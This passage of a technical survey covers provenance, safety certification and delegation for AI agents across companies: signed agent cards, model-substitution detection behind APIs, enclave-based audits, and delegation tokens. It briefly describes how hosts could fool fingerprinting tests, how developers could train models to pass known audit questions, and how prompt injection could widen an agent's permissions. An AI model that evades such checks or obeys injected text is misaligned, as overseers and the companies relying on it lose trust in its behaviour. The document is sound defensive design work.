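Rossoctl already checked that a card belonged to the agent presenting it, but it couldn't detect changes made to the card before it reached the cluster. An attacker who broke into B's file storage could edit the card so that other agents sent their documents elsewhere. The check would still succeed because B's real agent would be presenting the altered card.

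With the new method, B's build job signs the card and records the repository, the exact version of the code and the workflow that produced it. Rossoctl converts the card to a canonical encoding, checks the signature and log entry, and compares the signer with the one it expects. It also keeps its original check, since B's signature doesn't show which program is now using the card.

In audit mode, Rossoctl only reports bad signatures. In enforcement mode, it blocks cards with bad signatures but still accepts unsigned ones, so that teams can switch over gradually. The attacker could therefore easily bypass the new check by replacing B's signed card with an unsigned one. The build job also depends on the same kind of identity token that the TanStack attacker stole. Red Hat says that the work is not part of a supported product, and that the signatures do not prove an agent has the skills its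 card claims.

### Claims about training and release

Software companies already publish bills of materials, which list the components in a program. An AI bill of materials also lists the datasets and models and describes the training process, which a list of file hashes does not show.

In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose checking such information before a company uses a model. Training claims would cover the data, code, software environment, main settings and hardware. The developer would sign them as in-toto predicates tied to the model's hash. Release claims would cover the file format, any embedded code, malware scans, basic test results and the permissions the model needs. The release claims would be recorded in an AI bill of materials in the CycloneDX format.

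An automatic gate would then allow, quarantine or block the model. In their example, a team downloads a model with no known signer, in a format that can run code as it loads. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. If the team then opens it in a sandbox and it tries to contact an outside server, the gate can block the model.

The file-format rule seems the most dependable part, because the gate can inspect the file itself. The training claims depend on the developer's honesty, since a developer could sign the hash of one dataset and train on another without the gate detecting it. Tan and colleagues also accept that scanning can't reliably find a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger. Their four-page position paper includes a plan for testing the gate but no results.

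Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a chain that runs from the training data to each answer. It is an individual draft, without the IETF's endorsement, and its stated expiry date was 2 October 2026. Sharif reports no implementation. The chain has up to five signed records, and each after the first contains the hash of an earlier one:

1. The training data, as the root of a Merkle tree over every document.
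2. The model's weights.
3. Any compressed version, with the error that compression introduced in each layer.
4. The deployment, which ties a signing key to the weights on a particular service.
5. The answer, with hashes of the answer and the request, a time and a nonce.

An auditor could start from M's reading of one invoice and work back to the training data. The chain is weakest between the deployment and the answer. If M's host controls the signing key, it can run a cheaper model and sign that model's answers with M's key. The deployment record has a place for a hardware quote, which could help if the key existed only inside the measured environment. But the draft's steps for verifying the chain don't include checking that quote.

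### Testing a model behind an API

Company B calls model M through an API. B gets text back and never sees the weights, so it can't hash them. Unless the host provides hardware evidence, B can only judge the model by how it behaves.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers, then tested eight models at each of three popular services, 24 endpoints in all. Their fingerprinting tool sends chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. One service's "GPT-4o-mini" most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through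 Google and about 37% through the three resellers.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the tool on six endpoints where they knew the true model. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time. With a 3% error rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so false alarms can't easily explain 11 flagged endpoints. But the matched model wasn't always cheaper, and in four cases it was a newer or larger model from the same family. Zhang and colleagues say that a match supports a model's identity without proving it, and doesn't establish the seller's intent. The three services were also popular grey-market resellers, so their failure rate doesn't carry over to a host that B has a contract with.

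A host might also use a substitute model for only some of the answers, which *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. This is harder to detect because most of the answers are genuine and honest hosts also change a model's output through unpublished settings. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduced a test that needs only one API call per question and tried it on three public APIs. A later comparison ran this test with 200 requests, short answers and a threshold that allowed for varied honest settings. Under those conditions, it caught none of the cases in which a substitute wrote 10% of the answers.

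That comparison comes from *API-TAIL* (2026), an October 2026 paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies. Its method works for models whose weights are public:

1. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising it finds each answer from the API.
2. The auditor adjusts for the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, until the average score across the batch is about zero. This removes most of the effect of the host's settings.
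3. The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3, meaning at least three standard deviations more surprising than expected. If the scores followed a normal curve, only about one honest answer in 740 would do so.
4. The auditor flags the endpoint if the count exceeds a threshold set from 16 to 19 honest configurations.

The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on any of 26 endpoints presumed honest, and an audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 US cents in API charges. Detection depended heavily on the substitute. These are the detection rates for the open model Qwen3.8-27B when another model wrote 10% of 200 answers:

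| Substitute | Up to 30 tokens, fixed settings | Up to 400 tokens, default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release, from another host | 33% | 69% |
| Previous release, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller related model | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |

The result stayed at zero when the auditor doubled the number of requests. M's host could plausibly save effort or money by switching to the previous release without disclosing it, and the test performs worst in this case. The mixtures were simulated from real answers, and *API-TAIL* doesn't accuse any provider of substitution.

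For a closed model, B has no weights to run, but it may be able to compare M with the developer's own API. *KBF* (2026) does this with questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. Across 16 commercial endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a host money and raised no false alarms in 16 control tests. In simulations where the substitute handled 15% of requests, it detected 95% of cases. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses only the reasoning summaries that some hosted models return.

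Agents create another difficulty because their hosts often add hidden instructions. According to *AgentProv* (2026), these instructions can cause tests based on text to wrongly flag honest hosts. *AgentProv* instead compares which tools models call, and this method detected the difference in all 630 pairs of models tested. A determined host could still prepare for such tests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites earlier work in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

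Even a reliable test gives B evidence only about a batch of answers from a certain period. If it shows that M's host replaced about 20 of 200 answers, B still won't know for certain which model read the plumber's invoice.

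## Attaching a current safety certification to a component (2024–2026)

Even if company B could prove which model read the plumber's invoice, the insurer would still want to know whether anyone had tested that model for safety. A safety certification is a signed statement that a named version of a component passed a named assessment on a given date.

*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026), a conference paper, proposes a machine-readable record with six fields: an identifier for the property tested, a description in words, the metric, the value, the evidence and the context. In Zhao's example, an image classifier keeps 85% accuracy under a standard attack. The evidence field holds the hash of the classifier and a link to the test log, and the context field names the dataset and the software version.

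This record could be enough inside one company, where the same people run the tests and decide what to release. The insurer would also need to know who did the assessment, when it expires and where to check whether it has since been withdrawn, and Zhao's record has no fields for these.

### A sample certification

A fuller certification for B's document reader might look like this (the example is made up, and the hashes are cut short):

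```
component:   company B, document reader, version 3.2
covers:      program             90af...
             system prompt       5d07...
             tool list           c3e8...
             safety filter       1b94...
             model M, file list  77d0...
test:        hidden-instruction test, version 4, e27a...
result:      followed 6 of 500 hidden instructions (limit: 10)
scope:       invoices in English; no access to payment tools
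assessor:    company Q
tested:      21 September 2026
expires:     20 December 2026
status:      Q's status service, entry 1187
signature:   made with company Q's private key
```

The "covers" field lists the system prompt and safety filter as well as M's weights because they also affect the reader's behaviour. The system prompt is the standing text that B's software sends to M with every document, and the safety filter checks M's output. B can keep both private, since the token contains only hashes. An outsider might still guess a short prompt by hashing likely texts, so B should add a random string to the prompt before hashing it.

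The test has a hash too. Without one, Q could replace hard questions with easy ones and keep the same name and version number.

The certification has no nonce, because B will show the same one to every customer for three months. An impostor can therefore copy it, so the insurer has to match it with evidence about the component that handled the claim.

When agent D's report arrives, the insurer follows the records back to B's reader, fetches its certification and makes six checks:

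1. **Assessor.** Q's signature is valid and its key leads back to a trust anchor. The insurer also looks for Q on its own list of assessors for this kind of test, because a root authority can confirm who Q is but not whether Q knows how to test document readers.
2. **Component.** The hashes match the evidence from B's and M's servers. If M's host provides no evidence about the weights, the insurer has only the host's word for that entry.
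3. **Test and result.** The insurer accepts version 4 of this test. It can also set a stricter limit than Q's, and 6 failures in 500 is 1.2%.
4. **Scope.** The plumber's invoice is in English. The certification would not cover one in Italian.
5. **Dates.** The reader processed the invoice on 7 October, after the test and before the expiry date.
6. **Status.** Q's service reports that entry 1187 still stands.

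*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) sets out similar checks for an agency that uses a model to evaluate grant applications. Anyone with the signed evidence can confirm that the approved model, scoring rubric and prompt were loaded, and that the model evaluated the file the applicant submitted. The timestamp on the evidence must come from a trusted authority and be earlier than any dispute. The insurer should ask for the same kind of timestamp on a certification, because otherwise Q could write the certification after a claimant complained and backdate it.

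### Running the test inside protected hardware

Q's signature shows that Q vouches for the result, but B could have submitted a safer model for the test and then deployed a cheaper one. Several research groups have therefore run the test inside a trusted execution environment, so that the hardware can sign a record of which model was given which test.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. The developer wants to keep its weights secret. The auditor wants to keep its questions secret, because a developer who saw them could train the model to pass. The protocol works like this:

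1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and questions.
2. An enclave, which is software isolated by the hardware, creates a key pair. The hardware signs a statement that covers the enclave's software and its public key, and both sides check it.
3. The developer encrypts the model, the auditor encrypts the test, and each sends its files to the enclave.
4. The enclave runs the test. It publishes the result to a transparency log, along with a signed record of the hashes of the model and the test.
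5. Later, a second enclave serves the model to users. It loads the model only if the hash matches the logged one, and it returns each answer with a signed link to the prompt, the model and the test result.

The last step would give B evidence about the model behind one particular answer, which the tests in the previous section could not provide. Implementing step 4 requires care, though. According to the text, the signature covers the result, but the pseudocode passes only the two hashes to the signing function, so a host could change the score before it reaches the log.

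Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. In the enclave, Llama-3.1-8B compressed to 4 bits per weight produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a rented GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor outside an enclave, and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU; the paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the ordinary processor with the GPU. They expect that enclaves with GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

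The protocol lets a developer deploy the full model and offer the audit of the compressed one as an approximation, with a signed record that the compressed model was made from the full one. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 51.4% and the full one 58.9%. The compressed model gave 12 toxic answers out of 500 (2.4%) and the full one gave 13 (2.6%). That difference is too small to show whether compression affects safety. A cautious insurer would treat such a certification as covering the compressed model only.

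Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, had earlier used Intel's SGX to back up the claims in model cards, the short documents in which developers describe their models. Their verifier keeps a list of the claims each enclave program is approved to attest, so a program approved for measuring accuracy can't also attest claims about the training data. They tested it on small classifiers with 12,290 to 14.7 million parameters. Attesting an accuracy test added at most 0.35% to its running time.

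That figure isn't directly comparable with Schnabl and colleagues' much larger 48-fold overhead, because Duddu and colleagues compared each job with the same job already running in an enclave, which leaves out the overhead of the enclave itself. They also found that attesting a single prediction added between 40% and almost 4,000% to the time it took, because the hardware took roughly 30 milliseconds to sign and the smallest model took less than one millisecond to answer. They propose attesting a signing key once and then using it to sign each answer in software, which reduced the extra time for the smallest model to under a millisecond.

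Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to language models in PAL*M, using Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100. For an evaluation, their system hashes the model, tokenizer, test set and score, and adds the GPU's attestation. They ran MMLU and a translation test on Llama-3.1-8B and two models of about 4 billion parameters. They report under 11% overhead for common operations, again compared with the same protected machine.

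Datasets that stay outside protected memory take longer to process because the host could alter a record between readings, so the system has to hash each record as it uses it. Training software reads records in random order, so an ordinary hash chain would give a different value every time. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead multiply the records' hashes together, so the order doesn't matter. They include each record's index in its hash so that the host can't swap records unnoticed. This raised the time for one analysis of a large book collection from 332 minutes to 577. With the collection in protected memory, the overhead was 0.02%, and a safety test of 500 questions would easily fit there.

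The first system depends on Amazon as the hardware maker, the second on Intel, and the third on both Intel and NVIDIA. Duddu and colleagues also rely on outside certifiers to vouch for the quality of the test data. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the hardware.

None of the systems can show that a test is good. Duddu and colleagues point out that attesting a privacy-preserving training method would confirm that the developer used it, but not that the code was correct. Chantasantitam and colleagues' evaluation record covers a model and its tokenizer, but not a system prompt, tools or a safety filter. To certify B's reader, the software in the enclave would have to load and hash those too.

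These are research prototypes with small models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) mentions another confidential evaluation of a small language model in secure enclaves, and says such techniques would need to become much more efficient to work for frontier models.

A host without protected hardware could use the method in *IMMACULATE* (2026). The host publishes the hash of its reference model. With every answer, it returns a commitment to the scores the model gave at each step, which fixes those scores without revealing them. An auditor sends questions as an ordinary customer, then reveals its identity and demands a cryptographic proof about the recorded scores. Since the host can't tell which customer is the auditor until then, it can't run the certified model only for audits. Unlike the fingerprinting tests in the previous section, the method needs the host's cooperation.

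### Showing that a certification is the latest

Suppose that on 2 October another assessor, company P, tests the same version of B's reader on harder documents, and the reader fails. B keeps showing customers Q's certification. All six of the insurer's checks still pass, because nothing in Q's token is false.

B could also pay for the same test several times and show only the best result. Suppose a reader follows hidden instructions 2.4% of the time, and the test allows at most 10 failures in 500 new documents. The reader will average 12 failures, which is over the limit, but it will still pass about 34% of the time by luck. If B runs five independent tests, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.66⁵, or about 88%.

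There are four common ways to keep a signed statement current, and they differ in whether the insurer would ever hear about P's result:

| Method | How it would work here | Does it reveal P's result? |
|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | Q's certification lasts a week and Q must renew it | No, if Q keeps renewing |
| Status list | Q publishes a signed list of which certifications still stand | No, unless Q learns of it and withdraws its own |
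| Online query | The insurer asks Q about entry 1187 for each claim | No, unless Q learns of it and withdraws its own |
| Transparency log | All assessors record all results in a shared log | Yes, if P recorded it and the insurer searches by component |

Short expiry is the simplest option, since the insurer only has to check whether the certification has expired. It also limits the damage if Q discovers a mistake but can't tell everyone. However, Q has to issue 52 certifications a year instead of four.

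A status list can cover thousands of components in one file, so Q can't tell from the download which supplier the insurer is dealing with. However, the insurer's copy may be a few hours old. An online query returns the current status, but Q learns who is checking B and how often, and the insurer has to decide whether to keep paying claims while Q's service is down. The insurer could learn more by asking Q for its newest result for reader 3.2. The answer would reveal a later failure in Q's own tests, even if Q had never withdrawn the old certification, but not a failure in P's tests.

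If B and Q would both rather not mention a result, only the log can reveal it, and only if assessors have to record failures as well as passes. Requiring assessors to register each test before it starts, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, would be safer because the log would then also show tests with no reported result and repeated attempts at the same test.

The insurer also needs to know that it has seen every entry for the reader. An inclusion proof for Q's result does not cover later entries. The insurer could read the whole log or pay somebody to watch it. Alternatively, the log's operator could keep a signed index sorted by component, which would allow a short proof of the latest entry.

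The log in *Attestable Audits* doesn't fully solve this. The enclave publishes its result without the developer's approval, but the message must pass through a host that may belong to the developer or its supplier. Schnabl and colleagues exclude denial-of-service attacks, so whoever runs that host could block a bad result. Registering the test before it runs would at least show that a result is missing.

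Somebody also has to make the assessors use the log. Reid and colleagues use the term "federated governance" for settings where several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules. The insurer's suppliers could agree to accept only certifications from tests registered in advance, but the insurer would find it hard to impose this rule on suppliers it has no contract with.

### Changes that should void a certification

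The easiest rule to check is that a certification lapses when any hash under "covers" changes. The certification would then lapse after a spelling correction in the system prompt, just as it would if the model were replaced.

Zhao argues that the years-long certification processes used in aviation and car making cannot work for teams that release new models weekly or even daily. Suppose B releases a version every Monday and Q needs six weeks to assess one. B must run either uncertified software or a version that lacks six weeks of fixes, some of which may be for security holes.

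Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, propose different duties for different changes:

- If a change shifts benchmark scores or refusals past a set threshold, or adds a dangerous capability, the provider must evaluate the system again in full.
- If answers to a large fixed set of prompts drift past a threshold, the provider must update its documentation.
- If the provider changes a part such as the system prompt, safety classifier, tools, routing or tokenizer, it must log the change within a fixed period.

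They offer their thresholds only as illustrations and accept that a provider could tune its system to the fixed prompts while its behaviour on other prompts changes. European rules don't settle the question either. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the European Commission's guidelines give a rough computing-power threshold for a substantial modification, but it applies mainly to fine-tuning and leaves out many changes to the software around the model.

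These duties concern disclosure, and a certification probably needs stricter rules. New weights should void the certification, and so should a new compression of the same weights, as the drop in MMLU scores reported by Schnabl and colleagues suggests. A new system prompt or safety filter could change how often the reader follows hidden instructions, so Q should suspend the certification until B has repeated the test.

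Tools need separate treatment. If B gives its reader access to a payment tool, the reader may follow hidden instructions as often as before, but each failure could now transfer money. The old result would still be accurate, but the certification would no longer apply because its scope excludes payment tools.

A certification may also fail to carry over from one host to another. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter, on by default, to OpenAI models that don't have it on OpenAI's own API. They also found that Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it serves the open model gpt-oss-120b, while Groq does not. If B moved M to another host, B's own files would stay the same, but B's reader might behave differently.

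Repeating an automated test for every release is feasible. At the speeds Schnabl and colleagues measured, generating 500 answers of 256 tokens would take about 19 hours in their enclave and cost less than $8. The GPU would need 11 minutes. The slow part is the human work of choosing the tests, reviewing unusual failures and deciding what limit is acceptable. Q could do that work once or twice a year and approve an enclave program that tests each release automatically. Zhao's design has a similar automatic gate, and the prototype blocked releases that broke a preset safety policy. Fast, low-cost tests are also easier to repeat until one passes, so this arrangement would need the log more than a slow one does.

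### Who certifies components today

Most published safety results come from the companies that built the models. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Seven publish safety measurements, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request is the one in the published evaluation. One of the two researchers did all the scoring, and the other then checked the evidence.

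Often even the model names in safety reports and APIs don't match. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking", while its API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report doesn't specify which of them OpenAI tested. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Anthropic came closest to linking results to a release. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 says the evaluations used the final released version, but some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Reporting the worst case is sensible, but a certification with one model hash couldn't include such a figure.

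If M is a closed model, B therefore can't fill in the "model M" entry from public information. This is mostly because of what companies choose to publish. Replicate, a hosting company, already identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and lets customers call old versions by that hash.

An independent assessor such as Q may also need permission. Six of the nine companies have terms that forbid benchmarking or restrict competing products in language broad enough to cover benchmarking. Cohere, which had the highest percentage score for transparency in the study, bans benchmarking outright. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing by auditors and researchers.

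Less public safety evidence is available for agents than for models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 agents, found that most developers share little information about safety or evaluations. Companies can obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, but it covers how an organisation manages its AI work, not whether version 3.2 of a document reader passed a test. Enyedi proposes repositories in which human reviewers certify ordinary code modules before people or AI agents build with them, with machine-readable metadata for each module.

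A service from Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, may be the nearest thing to the token above. Duddu and colleagues report that a developer can send it a model, and it will compute certain metrics and sign a card with the results. The developer has to hand over the model, and the card can include only metrics that Hugging Face can compute, so the service would suit an open model better than B's reader, whose prompt, tools and filter are private.

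## Agent identity and delegation between companies (2025–2026)

A certification for version 3.2 of company B's document reader is of little use unless the insurer can tell it is dealing with that reader. The insurer would also want to know who allowed the reader to open this claimant's file. Engineers treat these as separate problems, called authentication (establishing who is asking) and authorisation (establishing what they may do).

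Companies designed their long-standing systems for identity and delegation for people and ordinary software. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey, explains that a company that applies these systems to agents unchanged usually ends up letting the agent reuse a person's login or giving it a permanent key with very broad access. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for tool calls, which found that none required any authentication.

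### What an agent's name is tied to

An agent can prove its name with several kinds of credential, and a successful check means something different for each (the names are made up):

| Credential | Example of a name | What a valid one shows | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE certificate | spiffe://b.example/reader | Company B's systems recognise this program as its reader | Company B |
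| Signed Agent Card | Document reader, b.example | Someone with B's key published this description | Company B |
| Decentralised identifier | did:key:z6Mk... | The caller holds a certain private key | Nobody |
| Verifiable credential | Any of the above | An issuer made a signed claim about the holder | The issuer |
| OpenID Connect ID token | jo.tan@insurer.example | A certain person logged in | The login provider |

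SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives names to workloads, the programs doing a job on a server. Company B writes rules for recognising its own programs, such as "started from package 90af on our cluster". A helper on each machine checks the running program against the rules and gives it a short-lived certificate, so the program needs no stored password. Prakash lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix among the companies that use SPIFFE, and says that it needs dedicated servers and issues certificates too slowly for agents that exist only briefly. The insurer also has to accept B's certificate authority as a trust anchor before it can rely on B's names.

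The IETF's WIMSE working group is writing standards for such names across systems. Its page, *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*, still listed the main documents as drafts in mid-2026. The group has also changed what a name refers to. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2025) defined a workload as one running instance of a program, but in the 2026 version (Salowey et al., 2026) a workload can have several running instances. Forty copies of B's reader could then share one name, so the name wouldn't show which copy read the plumber's invoice.

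In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that an IETF meeting in late 2026 discussed the same ambiguity in login standards. She asks what a service needs to know about a subagent that another agent created to do part of a task.

Agent Cards are part of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 for passing tasks between agents. An agent normally publishes its card at its owner's web address. Prakash points out that the agent declares its own identity on the card, without attestation. Even a card signed at build time doesn't show which program is answering.

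A decentralised identifier, or DID, is a name that leads to a public key without a central registry. Some DIDs contain the key, some point to a file on the owner's website, and others point to a blockchain entry. The first two types don't need a blockchain and work much like the names Prakash proposes in place of DIDs, though Prakash objects that most DID types depend on one.

A key by itself doesn't identify a company, so DIDs are often used with verifiable credentials. For example, an industry body could sign a claim that a certain DID belongs to company B, and B could show that claim to any insurer. In *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, Ni and Liu (2026) propose separate identities for agents within the WIMSE framework. According to Prakash, Ni and Liu's credential ties the agent's identity to its owner's.

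### One task through token exchange

Suppose a sixth company, T, runs an archive that holds the insurer's claim files. Jo Tan, a claims handler at the insurer, asks agent A to process claim 4471, and A asks agent B to extract the total from the invoice. B has to fetch the invoice from T, which has a contract with the insurer but has no record of B.

The usual tool for delegation between companies is OAuth 2.0, which lets one service use data held by another without knowing the user's password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) gives the example of a calendar that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. An authorisation server issues a signed access token, and the service holding the data checks it.

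A 2020 extension called token exchange covers a task that passes from one program to another:

1. Tan logs in, and the insurer's authorisation server issues a token that lets A read and annotate claim 4471.
2. A sends the task and the token to B.
3. B sends that token to the insurer's server, proves its own identity, and asks for a token that only allows reading.
4. The server issues the new token, and B presents it to T.

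The main contents of the two tokens would be:

```
Token that A receives        Token that B receives

sub:    Jo Tan               sub:    Jo Tan
scope:  read, annotate       scope:  read
act:    agent A              act:    agent B
                                     act:  agent A
```

The "sub" field names the person, and "act" names the agent acting for her. When B exchanges the token, the server can nest A's name inside B's entry. Under the standard, T should base its decision on Tan and B, and treat A's name as background information.

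The nested entry in an exchanged token is a record of the original chain, as *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) notes, so Prakash overstates the problem in saying that the token contains no such record. The entry's weakness is that only the insurer's server signs it. T receives the server's listing of A as an earlier actor, but nothing signed by A.

B also needs an identity that the insurer's server accepts, although the insurer may have no contract with B. The server must be online for every exchange, and the insurer can tell when B uses the archive. T relies on the server to reduce B's permissions, because T never receives the earlier token. Reece (2026) adds in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that an outside company can't verify for itself that Tan's name stayed the same along the chain.

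Both tokens also give Tan's name to companies that may not need it. Flanagan points out that a service can check an agent's authority without identifying who granted it, and warns that shared identifiers could let services combine their data about a person. The insurer could replace Tan's name with a random identifier that only the insurer's records link to her.

### A token that each company can narrow

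Another approach lets each holder restrict a token without asking the server. Google researchers published such a design, macaroons, in 2014. T would need the insurer's secret key to check a macaroon, and could use the same key to forge one. A later format, Biscuit, uses public-key signatures to avoid this. Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) builds on Biscuit.

In simplified form, an AIP-style token for claim 4471 would grow like this:

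```
When A receives it:
  0  insurer to A   read and annotate claim 4471
                    limit 500 cents, expires 09:44

When B receives it:
  0  insurer to A   (unchanged)
  1  A to B         read claim 4471
                    limit 100 cents, expires 09:30
                    reason: extract the invoice total

When T receives it:
  0  insurer to A   (unchanged)
  1  A to B         (unchanged)
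  2  B to T         read invoice.pdf in claim 4471
                    limit 20 cents, expires 09:20
```

T allows a request only if it falls within the limits of every block. The token's permissions are therefore the overlap of all three blocks, so B would gain nothing by writing "annotate" in block 2. AIP also rejects any token in which a block has broader limits than the one before it. B chose to add block 2 so that someone who steals the token from T can read only one file, and only until 09:20.

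B might try to delete block 1 and use the broader permissions in block 0. Biscuit prevents this with one-time keys. Each block contains a new public key, and the token carries the private key that matches the one in its last block. A uses the private key it received to sign block 1, then passes on only the private key that matches block 1's public key. Without the key A received, B can't turn the token back into the one A had.

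AIP's verifier doesn't add up what an agent has spent, so ten 90-cent calls could all pass under B's $1 limit and cost $9 in total, although the insurer allowed $5. Prakash leaves tracking the total to the software running the agents.

### Four proposals and their evidence

South and colleagues start from a person who delegates a task to an agent. In one of their examples, which is close to the insurer's case, a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent settle a patient's claim, and an impostor could pose as the hospital. They propose three tokens. An ID token identifies the person, an agent-ID token describes the agent, and a delegation token contains references to both, such as their hashes. The person signs the delegation token, which proves that he or she agreed to the delegation.

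Dalugoda's Human Delegation Provenance (HDP) protocol starts with a person's approval. It records what the person intended and which tools agents may use, but doesn't enforce those permissions. It then adds a signed entry, called a hop, for each agent that receives the task. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session number can check the record offline.

Reece's August 2026 draft, written for the WIMSE group, sets out ten requirements for delegation between organisations and deliberately doesn't propose a solution.

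| Proposal | Threats considered | What exists | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | Impersonation, agents exceeding their permissions, unclear responsibility; no formal attacker model | A framework | No measurements reported |
| Prakash | Seven kinds of adversary, including agents that widen permissions, domain hijackers, replay attackers and colluding agents | Software in Python and Rust | Speed, token size and 600 scripted attacks |
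| Dalugoda | An attacker who injects text, reads or replays tokens, forges them or adds hops, but has no access to the issuer's key | A TypeScript library and Python add-ons | Gives speed and size figures, but describes no test |
| Reece | Agents tricked into misusing their authority, altered user names, stale revocation data, substituted trust anchors | Requirements only | Nothing |

#### Turning instructions into permissions

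People usually instruct agents in ordinary language, which is too vague for an access system. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the instructions into formal rules for the person to check. When company A passes work to company B, B would translate A's limits into rules for its own systems and send those rules back for A or the user to approve.

They concede that a reviewer could miss a subtle mistake, and that a prompt injection could produce rules broader than the user intended. They therefore rely mainly on fixed limits on access to files and services, which ordinary software can enforce. Using existing login providers also has a drawback, because each provider could track which services an agent uses.

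#### AIP's tests

AIP's checks add very little delay. A token with five delegations took less than 0.75 milliseconds to verify, and each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes to its size. In ten runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash in which one agent delegated a task to another, AIP accounted for 2.35 milliseconds of the average 2.75 seconds. All the software ran on one computer, so these figures don't include delays between data centres.

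The security results are less informative. Prakash ran six kinds of attack 100 times each, and AIP rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed tokens also stopped four of the six kinds. The other two, exceeding a limit on the number of delegations and omitting the reason for a delegation, break rules that AIP introduced. The tests show that the software enforces its own rules, but not how well it would withstand an attacker looking for mistakes in them.

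One of the protections also appears to be weaker than Prakash claims. An agent publishes a signed identity document on its company's website, and Prakash says that a hijacker who replaced the document would fail the signature check without the agent's private key. But the document contains the public key used for that check, so the hijacker could insert a new public key and sign with the matching private key. Only a verifier that had stored the old public key would detect the change.

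#### HDP's single key

The current version of HDP signs every hop with the issuer's key. Dalugoda acknowledges that a hop therefore shows only that the issuer recorded it, not that the named agent produced it. For claim 4471, either A and B would each need a copy of the insurer's key, which would also let them forge Tan's original approval, or the insurer would have to sign every hop for them. Dalugoda plans separate keys for agents in the next version.

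Dalugoda also says that the signatures reveal a removed hop, but they don't if the removed hop is the last one. If B deletes it, the rest of the chain still passes all seven of HDP's verification steps. A simple hash chain has the same weakness.

#### Requirements without a solution

Reece separates two problems between companies with no earlier relationship. T can obtain company B's public key automatically, for example from a website, but confirming that the website belongs to the real company B is harder. No protocol can remove this check, but T might need to do it only once, because B can sign each new key with the previous one.

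Reece also wants T to check a delegation without contacting the insurer during the call. T would instead use a downloaded list of withdrawn permissions. The draft requires a maximum age for the list, and T should refuse the request if the list is older than that.

Reece also requires human approval for important actions. If the insurer required a person to approve any payment over $10,000, that rule would have to stay in force through every delegation. Each approval would cover one exact payment, such as $48,000 on claim 4471, and B could use it only once. The person might still approve the $48,000 without noticing that the invoice shows $4,800.

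All ten requirements assume that B has no other way into the archive. If B also keeps an old password for T, it can log in with that instead of using the token. The token would still be valid, but it wouldn't limit what B did.

### What permission leaves unproven

A valid token shows that B was allowed to read an invoice, but it doesn't identify the text that B later released, so agent D can't check the figure it receives.

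AIP comes closest to filling this gap. When B finishes, it can add a completion block with a hash of its result, and D could check the text it received against that hash. But completion blocks are optional, and B writes its own. A second company can also sign the block, but the current version doesn't require this.

A delegation record may not prove that A agreed to involve B. In token exchange, B may have A's token because A sent it or because B stole it. The standard includes an optional field that names who may act next, but without it the server has to decide whether to trust B. HDP's entries are signed with the issuer's key, so they don't prove A's consent either.

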